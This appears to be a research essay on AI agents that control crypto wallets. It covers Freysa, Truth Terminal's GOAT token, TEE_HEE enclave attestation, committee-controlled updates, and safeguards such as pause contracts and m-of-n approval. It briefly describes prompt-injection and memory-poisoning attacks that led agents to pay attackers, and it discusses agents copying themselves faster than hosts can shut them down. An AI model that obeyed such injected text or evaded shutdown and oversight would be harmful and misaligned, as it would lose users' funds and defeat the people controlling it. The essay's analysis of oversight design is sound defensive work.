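It is unclear whether this code ever ran the live Freysa. The guide and onchainlu both describe Nitro Enclaves, packaged code and a committee, but their accounts of the keys differ, and developers may publish a template that differs from their own system. An attestation from the live agent could confirm that it ran this code if the attestation's hash matched that of an image built from the public code. A sceptic would also need to know which variables the deployer had set.

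### Eternis and the bills

Freysa's developers were anonymous during the early games. onchainlu later named Srikar Varadaraj, the founder of Eternis, as the agent's creator. In May 2025, The Block reported that the team had quietly raised $30 million. PANews' summary of that report, *Eternis AI, the team behind Freysa AI, has raised $30 million*, lists three other co-founders: Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari, Ken Li and Augustinas Malinauskas.

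It is less clear what the investors bought. Coinbase Ventures told The Block that it had invested in Eternis. Selini Capital, a trading firm, said it had joined a funding round for FAI, Freysa's token, but would not comment on the $30 million. MergerLinks' *The investors completed the $30m funding round in Eternis AI* (2025) lists both firms as investors in the company, along with DVC and North Island Ventures. The $30 million may therefore include token purchases.

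Coinranking's *What is Freysa (FAI)?* says there was no private sale of FAI. That could be true of the launch, when the entire supply went into a public trading pool, but it doesn't fit Selini's account of a later round. Neither account makes the $30 million Freysa's own money, because investors in Eternis have a stake in a company, and people decide how that company spends it.

People also paid for the API keys that Freysa relied on, which onchainlu thought contradicted the project's goal. Plisio, by contrast, says the model runs inside the enclave, which is hard to reconcile with the hardware in the set-up guide. The recommended AWS server, an m5.xlarge, has four virtual processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor, far too little for a large language model. If the live agent used a similar machine, its model ran elsewhere.

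More income would not have solved this. The 30% of fees that stayed out of the Act I pool came to roughly $16,000, probably many times the cost of 482 replies from a model. But AWS and the model companies want a customer with a name and a means of payment, and that customer can cancel the service. Freysa's answers to The Block, which its developers relayed in December 2024, described blockchains as its only way to have its own money because it had no human identification. That lack also makes it hard for an agent to open the accounts it runs on.

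*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can sustain and extend its own operation economically without human involvement. Freysa did not meet that definition in early 2025 because people were funding its API keys.

### Sovereignty between updates

In onchainlu's argument for epochs, the agent has exclusive control during each epoch, and people can intervene only at scheduled transitions and in public. Agents do need updates, since one that could never change would keep its security flaws and would stop working when a company retired its model. The table applies the argument to each of the six powers, assuming that the live system worked as onchainlu described.

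| Power | During an epoch | At a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | The enclave | A new enclave, running code that the committee approved |
| Decide | The model, as long as its provider and the deployer pass on its answers faithfully | The committee can change the prompt, the model and the payment rules |
| Post | Unknown | Unknown |
| Change | Nobody, unless the deployer can alter the variables | The committee, with help from whoever starts the new enclave |
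| Supply | AWS, the model's provider and whoever pays them | The same |
| Stop | AWS and whoever administers the server | The same |

It is unknown who controlled Freysa's posts on X, because none of these sources covers the account's password. In December 2024, though, the developers relayed the agent's answers to The Block by email.

The biggest risk to the funds is what the committee may approve. A schedule limits when the committee can act, but onchainlu mentions no limit on what an update can contain. The committee could approve code that prints the private key or sends the whole balance to one of its members. The old enclave would check that the update had enough approvals, and the model would have no vote.

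The size of this risk depends on who sits on the committee, but onchainlu doesn't name the members or say how many there are and how many must agree. Suppose there are five members and three must agree. If three work for Eternis, the company can rewrite the agent by itself, but if only two do, it needs an outsider's support. The length of an epoch also matters, because exclusive control constrains people seriously if it lasts six months but hardly at all if it lasts a day.

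Publishing the updates helps people who have time to react. Players who dislike a change can stop paying for messages, but donors can't take back what they gave. A mandatory delay after approval would at least let outsiders inspect the new code and object before it gained access to the money.

Someone with access to the AWS account has to start the new enclave. That person can also block an update after the committee approves it, either by ignoring it or by switching off the old enclave before the handover.

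The design therefore supports a weaker claim than sovereignty. If the attestation is sound and the deployer can't redirect the model, nobody can take the agent's money between updates just by using its key, and changing the code requires several people to act in public. That would be an improvement on one developer with a password. But the committee can still decisively intervene, so by Hu and Rong's test it has control of the agent.

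### Act IV and the treasury by 2026

Plisio reports that Act IV ran for 18 days from 22 February 2025, with more than 1,200 AI "Twins" that users had created. Instead of players trying to talk Freysa out of a prize, the Twins competed for influence on a closed social network where people could not take part directly. Each Twin cost 0.09 ether to enter, so 1,200 entries would have brought in 108 ether. That could have covered the reported prize pool of more than $200,000 at any ether price above about $1,850.

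The organizers divided the rewards among the most successful Twins. According to Plisio, the game ran entirely inside enclaves, which might have kept people from rewriting a Twin's messages. Plisio does not explain who could sign the payments or change the scoring that determined who received them. A person could therefore have controlled the prize even if a Twin wrote all its posts by itself.

The project later moved from games towards software. In August 2025 it released Enchanted, a private AI app that Bankless, a crypto publication, called a meaningful step for privacy in everyday technology. Coinranking also lists Silo, a chat service, and ML.INK, a platform for deploying agents, among the project's products.

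The total value of all FAI tokens fell steeply over the same period. It was about $221 million in mid-February 2025, according to onchainlu, and $16.3 million on 26 June 2026, according to Bannon (2026) in *Freysa (FAI) Price Tops $0.0020*. Neither figure estimates the agent's wealth, because thousands of people own the tokens.

The size of Freysa's own funds is much harder to establish. onchainlu and Plisio both mention a $10 million grants fund, and Plisio says the investor Justin Bram gave $500,000 to start it. Neither says who approves the grants or signs the payments. Plisio also reports that some of the largest FAI balances are at "known team or treasury addresses", which does not show whether the agent can spend any of that FAI.

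The project's plans suggest that people managed the treasury. CoinMarketCap's *Latest Freysa (FAI) News Update* describes a plan for the first quarter of 2026 to give FAI holders power over code upgrades, treasury management and the training of the AI. People could not hand over these powers if an enclave kept them from everyone. In April 2026, Plisio still described the transfer as a plan.

Freysa's profile on DEX Screener, a site that tracks token prices, nevertheless credits the agent with "its own treasury" and absolute sovereignty. The profile does not list the treasury's address, which a reader would need to look up the balance or check whether payments require a committee's approval.

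## How the press and token buyers read the experiments

Traders associated the token GOAT with Truth Terminal, $TEE with TEE_HEE and FAI with Freysa. Owning a token did not give anyone a share of the agent's wallet. The tokens' prices depended on attention, and the idea of a machine acting alone attracted a lot of it.

### GOAT's rise and fall

An anonymous user of pump.fun, a website for creating memecoins, launched GOAT in October 2024 and tagged Truth Terminal on X. The bot then endorsed the token. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* dates GOAT's lowest price to 10 October, so trading had begun by then.

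The story spread on Tuesday 15 October, when an X account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, known for alarming posts about AI, wrote that Andreessen had sent bitcoin to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild" and that the agent had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* reports that GOAT doubled by the end of the day, as people who had apparently misread the post wrote that the chatbot had created its own coin. Protos' figures imply a smaller rise, from $150 million on Monday to $225 million on Tuesday.

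At least one well-known trader, Arthur Hayes, bought because of the false version of the story. Another DL News report quotes him as saying he "immediately aped in" (bought without much research) when he heard about "an AI launching its own memecoin and religion".

Corrections came quickly. Ayrey wrote on X that the bot "didn't actually make it". The Defiant's *GOAT Memecoin Soars Above $300 Million Valuation* quoted a statement from Andreessen that he had no role or financial interest in GOAT and owned none. The price kept climbing, so buyers either had not seen the corrections or did not care who had launched the coin.

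Buyers seemed to care who wrote the bot's posts. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, reports that GOAT plummeted when someone took a spelling mistake as a sign that the author was human. Language models can misspell words too, so the mistake didn't prove that a human wrote the post, and the price soon recovered. This is the best evidence that buyers were paying for machine authorship, but it is only one episode, crypto prices swing for many reasons, and Lazar does not say how far the price fell.

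GOAT peaked in November 2024 and has since lost about 99% of its value, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*.

| Date | Quoted value of all GOAT tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024 | About $19,500 | CoinMarketCap |
| 15 October 2024 | $225 million | Protos |
| 17 October 2024 | $300 million, then $278 million | DL News |
| 20 October 2024 | About $520 million | Lazar |
| By 25 October 2024 | A high of about $850 million | Lazar |
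| 17 November 2024 | About $1.36 billion | CoinMarketCap |
| Latest listing | $14.1 million | CoinGecko |

It passed $600 million at some point between 20 and 25 October.

### Did an AI launch a coin and become a millionaire?

Truth Terminal did not launch the GOAT coin, and whether it became a millionaire depends on the date and on what counts as having money. Daily Dot summarized the viral post as claiming that the AI was essentially worth $150 million, but that was the quoted value of all GOAT tokens combined. The bot's wallet held 1.93 million of about a billion tokens, or 0.19%, worth roughly $290,000 at that price.

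On 20 October, GOAT reached $0.52 and Truth Terminal's tokens passed $1 million on paper. DL News was right to write that week that the AI wasn't a millionaire, because the tokens were gifts held in a wallet that Ayrey managed. DL News adds that Ayrey had confirmed in July that he created the bot's bitcoin wallet too. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) lists only $17,485 under Truth Terminal's management on 30 November 2025, though that figure may not cover all its wallets.

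The bot's endorsement of GOAT is harder to classify. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called it an "apparently independent choice", and The Information wrote that the bot immediately hyped the coin without prompting from Ayrey. Ayrey may not have suggested the endorsement, but he later told the BBC that he checked repeatedly with the model first, which doesn't fit "immediately". Lazar adds that Ayrey selected which posts the bot replied to, so he presumably also selected those in the conversation where a stranger obtained the bot's Solana address.

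Many reports were more accurate in the text than in the headline. SolanaFloor's *How Did an AI-Generated Meme Coin Reach $300M Market Cap?* explains that a third party launched GOAT. Lazar's headline refers to the "First AI Agent Millionaire", but the article says that Ayrey acts for the bot after consulting it, as "the agent's agent". The text of The Donut's newsletter item *How a bot created a new "meme religion"* (2024), however, claimed more than its title. It called the bot "the first known autonomous AI millionaire in history" on 29 October, nearly two weeks after DL News had published Ayrey's correction.

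Horowitz and Andreessen wrote, accurately but misleadingly, that the $50,000 grant had sparked the bot's "ambition to launch its own token", which eventually led an anonymous developer to create GOAT. A week earlier, Andreessen had described the same money as an unconditional research grant to the bot "and its creator @AndyAyrey", which supports Protos's contention that he knew he was funding a person.

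Protos took the opposite view, calling the popular version a "sensational fake news story" and attributing the whole episode to Ayrey's storytelling. Protos is right about who had control, but it understates the model's role. A language model wrote the posts that inspired a stranger to make GOAT, and there is no evidence that Ayrey planned the coin with that stranger. Lazar notes, however, that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something similar. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), an academic paper, correctly reports that the bot's tweets inspired an anonymous user, who created the coin, and that the bot then endorsed it.

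### $TEE and what an attestation leaves out

TEE_HEE first appeared at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October 2024, according to Phala, and someone created $TEE on Ethereum 89 minutes later. Phala writes that the token's quoted value reached $45 million at noon that day, but the token didn't exist yet at noon, so Phala may have meant midnight. Deep Tide TechFlow reports a similar value, close to $50 million within six hours of the launch.

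The agent's makers disowned the token, and its X profile carried a notice that it had no connection to any token. But the agent had given its wallet address in its first post, and traders were watching that address. Deep Tide TechFlow repeats an X user's finding that the first address to send money to the agent had also bought $TEE very early and kept most of it. Other traders noticed and rushed to buy.

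The sender may have been an insider, as a suspicious reader would think, or an early buyer of $TEE. Anyone could send money to the agent's address once the agent had posted it, and an early buyer had a good reason to, because the transfer made the token look connected to the agent. If the money arrived before the agent's first post, the sender must have known the address in advance. The blockchain record would show when it arrived, but Deep Tide TechFlow does not give the time.

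Phala argued that the attestation data dispels such suspicions by making it "easy to verify that no link exists between the AI agent and the token", and said that the enclave guarantees this. It also said that the token had nothing to do with the agent's developers.

The argument works reasonably well for the agent. Someone who inspected the attested program could check whether it had any way to create a token. A simpler check is to compare the address that created $TEE, which is visible on the blockchain, with the address the agent had posted as its own.

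The argument fails for the developers. If one of them had created $TEE on a laptop, using a private key that was never in the enclave, the program inside the enclave and its attestation would have been the same. The attestation therefore can't show whether the developers had anything to do with the token.

Investigators could instead trace where the creator's address got its ether and where any profits went. A trail to one of the developers would be strong evidence of a link. Finding no trail would be weaker evidence against one, since anyone can generate new addresses. The public disavowal is also some evidence against one, because a developer who still held $TEE would have lost money by discouraging buyers. A developer who had already sold would not have.

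Phala's marketing may have added to the confusion by calling the agent "unruggable" in a post headed "TEE Meme Coin Community". The word is memecoin slang for a project whose makers can't run off with the money. Here it described the agent's keys, and securing those did not protect people who bought $TEE, a token created by an unknown person outside the enclave.

By late 31 October, $TEE's quoted value had fallen to $20 million. Someone who bought at $45 million and sold at $20 million would have lost 56%. Deep Tide TechFlow says some people profited while many others were left with losses, but it gives no numbers.

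### FAI: who gained from a sovereign agent

Freysa's token began trading the day after the game opened. onchainlu reports that the entire supply of about 8.2 billion FAI went into a public trading pool with 30.1 ether, and that the project permanently gave up the ability to withdraw either. onchainlu calls the distribution "seemingly" fair.

The caveat is reasonable. The pool opened with 30.1 ether and 8.2 billion FAI. At about $3,590 per ether, the price implied by the reported value of Freysa's first prize, each FAI cost about $0.000013, which matches the lowest price that onchainlu gives. If the pool kept the product of its two amounts constant, as in the earlier SCOOP example, the first buyer could have spent 3 ether, about $10,800, and received 9% of all FAI. Those tokens had a quoted value of about $59 million at the peak. The whole supply was on sale to everyone under the same pricing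 rule, but people who knew when the sale would start could buy first.

CoinMarketCap's *Freysa price* dates that peak to 5 January 2025, at $0.08 per token, about 6,000 times the opening price. The quoted value of all FAI was then about $654 million, far more than the pool contained. In a constant-product pool, multiplying the ether by x divides the tokens by x, so the price rises by a factor of x². A 6,000-fold rise therefore needs only about 78 times as much ether, or roughly 2,300 ether, worth $8.4 million at the same ether price. The pool could have paid holders only a little over a cent per dollar of quoted value, though they could also look for buyers on other exchanges.

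According to Mobula's *Freysa AI*, a profile on a token data site, 15% of each message fee in Freysa's games also went towards buying FAI for the player's wallet. This fits the developers' statement that half of the 30% kept out of the prize pool would go back to players. The purchases were never a large source of demand, since the prizes imply a total of only about $16,000 even if the rule applied in all of the first three Acts. They did give every player a small stake in the token's success.

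By mid-February 2025, FAI had fallen to $0.027. CoinMarketCap now values all FAI at about $11.75 million, and CoinGecko's *Freysa AI* page values it at $13.2 million, both about 98% below the peak. Over the same period, the number of holders rose from 96,794 to about 108,450. These figures count wallets. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of memecoin manipulation, describes how creators spread tokens over many wallets of their own to make ownership look dispersed. There is no evidence that Freysa's team did this, but a holder count can't rule it out.

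Describing Freysa as sovereign helped sell FAI, a token with little other purpose. onchainlu praised the agent's technology but found almost nothing in the project's documentation about what FAI was for. Early buyers who sold around January gained from the description, as did the team if it held much FAI. The description may also have helped Eternis, the company behind Freysa, raise money. People who bought in January and held on lost nearly all the money they put in.

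However, the effect of the description is hard to separate from general enthusiasm for AI tokens. Yu and colleagues found that agent tokens as a group peaked in January 2025. The largest, ai16z, peaked on 9 January, four days after FAI. FAI's fall therefore does not show that buyers had discovered anything about who controlled Freysa.

### Reasons to overstate autonomy, and to understate it

Anyone who owned one of these tokens gained if other people believed in the agent. Ayrey's GOAT holdings were worth over $800,000 on 25 October, so his public correction went against his financial interest and deserves extra weight. Companies also had commercial interests. Nous Research wrote that existing agents "cannot prove their autonomy" while presenting its own agent as the solution, and Phala sold the kind of computing that solution needed.

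The story of an agent that escapes, wins over a billionaire and creates a currency works both as an advertisement for a memecoin and as a warning about AI. People who fear AI can therefore have the same incentive to spread it as people who promote AI. The post that set off the misreading came from an account that warns about AI, and it probably raised GOAT's price more than most paid promotion could have.

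An operator may also overstate a bot's autonomy to avoid blame, for example by saying "the AI chose it" when a token the bot recommended collapses. Whether the public would accept this is uncertain. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, cites research in which people held more autonomous machines more responsible for mistakes, but also a study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners they perceived as having less agency.

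Fewer people had reason to understate the agents' autonomy. Andreessen had a reason once GOAT took off, because a research grant to a person is easier to defend than a payment that let a machine act in the markets. Ayrey had to reassure people that somebody was watching a bot that produced obscene posts, and he told them he monitored it in case he needed to "stop it from saying something racist". Sceptical publications also had a reason, because a bot secretly controlled by a human makes a better story.

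The most useful testimony comes from developers whose business depends on agents. Yu and colleagues interviewed the teams behind ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which people had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025. The Virtuals team said there were "not a ton that are advanced execution level". The ElizaOS team said "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, a remark that partly served its own interest because it planned a marketplace where people would supply that insight.

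Yu and colleagues also examined ten prominent projects. Only three actively traded pooled money. Four had public blockchain addresses, but the researchers couldn't establish for any of the four whether the software made the transactions or a person signed them.

### What people believe about autonomous agents

No one appears to have published a survey asking buyers of GOAT, $TEE or FAI what they thought the agents could do. The posts by Hayes and others are anecdotes, and people who post about a token are not a fair sample of its buyers.

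Research on other kinds of AI suggests most people are less credulous than the people who wrote the viral posts. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) asked people to rate the agency of real AI systems on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest-rated, a game-playing AI called Cicero, averaged only 39. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants credited chatbots with moderate agency, and about 31% said the people behind the AI had control.

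But *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) found that 63.5% of participants agreed that current agents have social intelligence, and that participants based this view mainly on visible behaviour, such as responding to emotions, rather than on assumptions about the agent's intentions. Everyone on X could see Truth Terminal's jokes and replies, but not the wallet's key or Ayrey choosing among drafts.

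Explaining how an agent works may not change the impression much either. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes people who set up their own AI companions, understood how they worked and still experienced them as having a perspective of their own. One participant said that she knew AI had no consciousness but that her companion felt more like "a being with a soul". As far as the study describes, these people had no money at stake in the illusion. A similar attitude could explain why GOAT survived Ayrey's correction, since a buyer can know that a man runs the account and still enjoy treating the bot as a character with plans.

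Researchers could test how much the claim of autonomy matters by showing people the same bot and token, telling half of them that a person approves every post, and asking how much they would pay for the token. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) used a similar design, describing a hypothetical assistant called Corion as autonomous to some participants but not to others and comparing their reactions.

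### What buyers gained and lost

GOAT is the only one of the three tokens whose buyers' results have been measured. Yu and colleagues reconstructed the profits and losses of 287,946 wallets through the end of February 2026, counting completed sales and the value of unsold tokens. Of these wallets, 53.8% had lost money and 35.8% had made money, and the median result was a loss of one cent. The top 1% of profitable wallets took 78% of the gains.

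All the GOAT wallets together were $24.1 million ahead, which seems odd for a token that had lost nearly all its value. Trading only moves cash from buyers to sellers, so a combined surplus must consist largely of the quoted value of unsold tokens, or come from errors in the method. There are certainly some errors, because the researchers worked from daily balances and could not tell a purchase from a gift or a transfer. Someone who moved GOAT to a new wallet at the peak would appear to have bought it at the peak price. This may explain why one wallet shows a loss of $96.8 million when the largest gain was $7 million.

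Across all 11 projects in the study, 925,323 wallets lost a combined $191.7 million. About 87% of that total comes from a single project, Aiccelerate DAO, with fewer than 10,000 wallets, so the fall in prices is more representative. The tokens dropped by an average of 93% from their peaks, while SOL, the main currency of the blockchain they traded on, fell by 54% from peak to trough during the study. Two of the three researchers work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses.

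Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, tracked a wider group of 275 AI-related tokens, with figures that now run to 1 September 2026. The tokens' combined value fell by 36.4% in 17 months, from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion. The decline is smaller partly because the group includes large infrastructure projects and leaves out tokens listed only as memecoins, and partly because the figures start in April 2025, after the worst of the crash.

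Neither study covers $TEE or FAI. The two tokens' price histories show what someone who bought at the peak price would have lost, but not how many people bought at that price, how much they spent or whether they believed an AI was in charge.

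## Which powers over an agent's money people should keep

An operator who can use an agent's private key can steal its money, but can also rescue it when something goes wrong. Ayrey kept that access and called himself a guardian. TEE_HEE's builders gave it up for at least a week, and Freysa's later design moved much of it to a committee. Anyone who sets up an agent with funds must decide who may sign its payments, who may change the agent and who may stop it.

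### The case for keys that no human can use

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of agents that hold their own keys, and analysed recordings of ten public talks. Most interviewees build or fund such agents, or run the systems that host them. Their main motive was trust. One said that people in crypto markets trust these agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans", so nobody will sell all the holdings at once and crash the price.

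The argument for having an enclave hold the key is that people might be tempted to steal the money. An operator could take users' deposits, and so could an employee or a burglar who finds the key. If a sound enclave holds the key and the agent's passwords, none of them can steal the money or impersonate the agent, and users can read the published code instead of guessing whether a stranger is honest. Another interviewee thought the only way to prevent back doors was to run the agent in an enclave and prove each decision cryptographically.

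Supporters also value continuity. The creator of a blockchain social app told Hu and colleagues that people come and go, while an agent can keep carrying out a policy without anyone waking at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. An operator without a key also can't give in to demands to stop a payment.

Some advocates think an agent needs its own money to count as an agent at all. *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence*, a statement by Ritual, a company that builds blockchain systems for AI, lists keys, memory, computing power and money among the things a system must be able to keep. Ritual cares about whether someone else can seize the permissions that turn the agent's output into action. Nous Research defines property as what one can independently defend, which leads to a similar view that the money belongs to the agent if the agent can keep everyone else away from its key.

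The practical argument is much better than the one about ownership, which defines owning something as being able to defend it. Most people could not defend their savings against a determined thief, but they still own them because courts and police defend their claim. A thief may be very good at defending what he stole, but that does not make him its owner. The definition is also awkward for an agent like Freysa, which kept everyone out of its funds until somebody talked it into paying.

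The practical argument also has a weakness, because sealing the key protects depositors from the operator but leaves them relying on the model. One interviewee was confident that AIs won't trick people as humans do, but Hu and colleagues list deception, errors and hallucinations among the known failings of language models.

### The case against

Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency gives agents ways to cause harm that a bank account would not, and they group these under three headings. "Autonomy" means no bank or government can halt or undo a payment. "Anonymity" means addresses carry no names, so investigators may be unable to trace a fraud to an agent, or even to tell that an agent committed it. "Automaticity" means a smart contract guarantees payment, so an agent can hire strangers who would otherwise have no reason to trust it.

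In their running example, an operator tells an agent to grow its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. If someone later shuts the agent down, the contract keeps running and can keep attracting victims.

Much of this applies to any agent with a crypto wallet, even if its operator has a copy of the key. Marino and Juels cite AIXBT, an agent that sent an attacker $100,000 in ether after a command injection attack. A copy of the key could not have reversed that payment, but it lets an operator move the remaining money to a new address as soon as they notice the first bad payment. Without a key, the operator can at best switch the agent off, which may leave no one able to move the money.

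A manipulated agent may also keep paying long after the attacker has gone. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees described an attack on Spore.fun, a project in which agents issue tokens and produce offspring. The attackers filled an agent's social media feed with talk of "Betty's token" until the agent believed it owned the token. People can't correct a belief like that in a sealed agent if they have no way to edit its memory.

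Marino and Juels concede that blockchains are easier to control than their argument assumes. Exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money can check who their customers are, and Ethereum has undone transactions at least once. Some issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value such as one dollar, can freeze the tokens they issue. An agent that keeps its savings in such a stablecoin therefore depends on the issuer, even if no human has ever seen the agent's key.

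The remaining objection concerns liability. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, distinguish an "accountability gap", where nobody can find a person to hold responsible, from an "incapacitation gap", where the responsible person is known but can't change the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides where payments come from. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. If an agent's key is sealed, a court could similarly order its developer to return stolen money that the developer has no way to send.

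Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing tort, contract and agency law can't close the accountability gap on their own. The law needs ways to identify who is responsible, trace causes and establish who had authority. For financial transactions, it also needs funds to pay for the harm. An agent with an unrecoverable key may hold plenty of funds that no court can reach.

A developer told Hu and colleagues that the team behind an agent was still legally responsible for the agent's actions because "we control its liveliness", even though someone else had launched a coin connected with it. If courts agreed that liability follows control, developers could hope to reduce it by giving up their access to the agent's key. Making whoever launches an agent answerable for its payments, regardless of who can sign them, would remove that incentive.

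### Secret interference and open intervention

Hu and colleagues argue that people need a way to stop sealed agents, because the agents run on unreliable models, but that a kill switch defeats the purpose of sealing them by keeping a human in control. This treats two aims as one. The first is to ensure that the operator can't spend the agent's money, write its posts or change its code unnoticed. The second is to ensure that nobody can do these things, even publicly and for a good reason.

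Almost everything the interviewees hope for requires only protection from secret interference. Depositors are safe from a dishonest operator if the operator can't take their money, and letting a group of outsiders publicly halt a payment to a scammer doesn't harm them. The exception is resistance to censorship, since any group that can halt a scam can also halt a payment it merely dislikes. Even Ritual, which talks of emancipation, says that a system nobody can retire is not secure, and wants ways to revoke programs that turn out to be compromised.

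People can keep the power to stop an agent's payments without having the power to take its money. A smart contract can let whoever has a certain key pause all payments but not send any, and everyone can see on the blockchain when they use it. They could still hold the money hostage by never lifting the pause, so a careful design makes each pause expire after a few days unless several people agree to extend it.

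Accounts of Spore.fun show how loosely people use words like "unstoppable". Hu and Rong write that even the original deployers can't terminate its agents. But a developer told Hu and colleagues that the team had added a kill switch, which makes the server stop running an agent if the total value of its token falls for two weeks. Perhaps both accounts are true, and the deployers can't stop an agent at will but the server does so automatically. Either way, it is a poor safety rule, because it wouldn't stop an agent running a profitable scam.

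For now, switching an agent off is usually possible. One of the interviewees said that most agents would collapse if someone cut their data feeds or access to a model. Qu and colleagues describe how this could change. An agent that earns enough to cover its costs still depends on its host, so shutting down one machine stops it however rich it is. If it can rent new machines and copy itself to them, it survives as long as it starts copies faster than people shut them down:

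λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

If an agent starts three working copies a week and hosts remove two, the number of copies would keep growing. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. Copying also puts the agent's money at risk if the copies share a wallet and each has the private key, because any host that runs a copy outside an enclave can read the key and take the money.

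### What each design protects and how it fails

Several designs prevent secret interference and still leave people a way to step in.

Delayed release, as in TEE_HEE's seven-day timer, protects followers from the operator for a fixed period without locking the money away permanently. But nobody can move the money in an emergency before the period ends. The program could show outsiders that the period has ended by sending the funds to a new address at that moment.

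M-of-n approval protects against one dishonest person and also against one careless one. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of losing their key in a given year, independently of the others. A wallet with a single key then has a 5% chance of becoming unusable. If two people must both sign, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Under a three-of-five rule, the money is stuck only if at least three members lose their keys:

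10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The rule fails if the members are not independent, which is the open question about Freysa's committee, or if they approve requests without checking them. Marino and Juels want researchers to study how agents might deceive people into approving requests this way. If members have to approve every payment, they are also making the agent's decisions for it. The rule works better for rare events, such as code changes. One interviewee in Hu and colleagues' study suggested having a group co-sign an agent's upgrades or freeze the agent.

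Publishing updates before they take effect stops an operator from secretly changing the agent. As with Freysa's updates, this works only if readers have time to react and some power to object. Publishing the code but not the system prompt is close to useless if the operator can use a new prompt to make the agent give its money away.

Spending limits help against both thieves and persuasive strangers if a program outside the model enforces them, as in Uchibeke's simulated bank. But an attacker can still take the money slowly by staying under the limit, and limits offer little protection against anyone who can raise them. If the limit is a setting on the operator's server, a dishonest operator can change it in seconds. Putting it in a smart contract lets outsiders read the code and see who is allowed to change it.

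A key can be split among several parties so that no single machine ever holds all of it. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* describes a version in which several servers each run the agent and hold one share of the key. The servers agree on a transaction and then sign it together without reassembling the key. The money stays safe even if a minority of the servers are compromised.

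In that version, the user starts with the complete key and splits it, so the user could keep a copy. To prevent this, the servers can generate their shares jointly, so the whole key never exists anywhere. Outsiders also can't see the arrangement on the blockchain, because a jointly computed signature looks like any other. A contract with an m-of-n rule, by contrast, shows how many approvals it needs. Splitting the key also doesn't help much against persuasion. If all the servers run the same model and read the same message, a trick that fools one will probably fool most of them.

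A reply to the same post proposed replacing the key with a contract that would hold the money and pay out only when it received a cryptographic proof that the agent's published program had produced the request. This would leave no key to steal, but such proofs are very hard to compute for large models, and a valid proof would not show that the program had decided wisely.

### A $10,000 wallet under three kinds of trouble

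Suppose Dana's tipping agent now has $10,000 in a smart contract. The agent's key can send up to $200 in any 24 hours. A larger payment appears on the blockchain as a request and goes through 24 hours later unless someone cancels it. Nobody can change the limit or the delay. Dana and two independent reviewers, Amir and Lucy, can each cancel a request or suspend the agent's key. Those powers don't let any of them send money, but Dana still has a copy of the agent's key.

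If Dana turns dishonest, the fastest theft is to send $200 at once and request the other $9,800. When Amir or Lucy suspends the key within a day, the loss is $200. When both miss the request, everything is gone. If each has a 10% chance of missing it, and they miss things independently, both do so 1% of the time, and the average loss is:

0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $298

The 1% figure depends on the two reviewers failing independently. If both rely on the same alert service and it breaks down, the chance of losing everything is much higher. And if Dana were the only person who could cancel requests, the public could watch the theft during the one-day delay but couldn't stop it.

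A patient thief would steal in small amounts. Dana could send $200 a day to new addresses that appear to belong to programmers receiving tips. This would take $2,800 in two weeks and empty the wallet on day 50. Only someone who checks the recipients would notice, so the reviewers need to check samples of small payments as well as respond to large ones.

If Dana is honest and a stranger persuades the agent to send $5,000, three people have a day to cancel the payment. The stranger would do better to ask for $200, which can go out without the delay, and better still to plant a false memory that redirects every tip. If the stranger did this at the start of Dana's ten-day holiday and the reviewers ignored small payments, the stranger would collect $2,000. A $100 limit would halve that loss, but every honest tip between $100 and $200 would then have to wait a day.

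If Dana dies, nobody pays the server bill. The hosting company deletes the machine and the agent's key with it, and Dana's own copy of the key may be on a laptop that nobody can unlock. If so, everyone can still see the $10,000 on the blockchain, but nobody can spend it. If Dana had paid for a year in advance, the agent could keep running with nobody maintaining it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper on what happens to agents after the people they act for die, calls such agents "feralized".

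| Event | Loss if someone reacts within a day | Loss if nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Dana requests the whole balance | $200 | $10,000 after 24 hours |
| Dana takes $200 a day | $200 | $10,000 after 49 days |
| A stranger talks the agent into one payment of $5,000 | Nothing | $5,000 after 24 hours |
| Dana dies and the agent's key is lost | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Reacting quickly doesn't help in the last case, because the reviewers, Amir and Lucy, can't send money or replace the key. Dana could have let them appoint a new key together after 30 days' public notice, but then they could conspire to take all the money. Giving Dana a veto during the 30 days would prevent that, but a dishonest Dana could use it to keep the money frozen after a failed theft. Adding a third reviewer and letting any two of the three override the veto would be a reasonable compromise, although two dishonest reviewers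 could still take the money.

### Agent wallets in 2026

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of projects that combine AI agents and blockchains, found that most either advise people or act within limits that people set. Products from large companies do the same.

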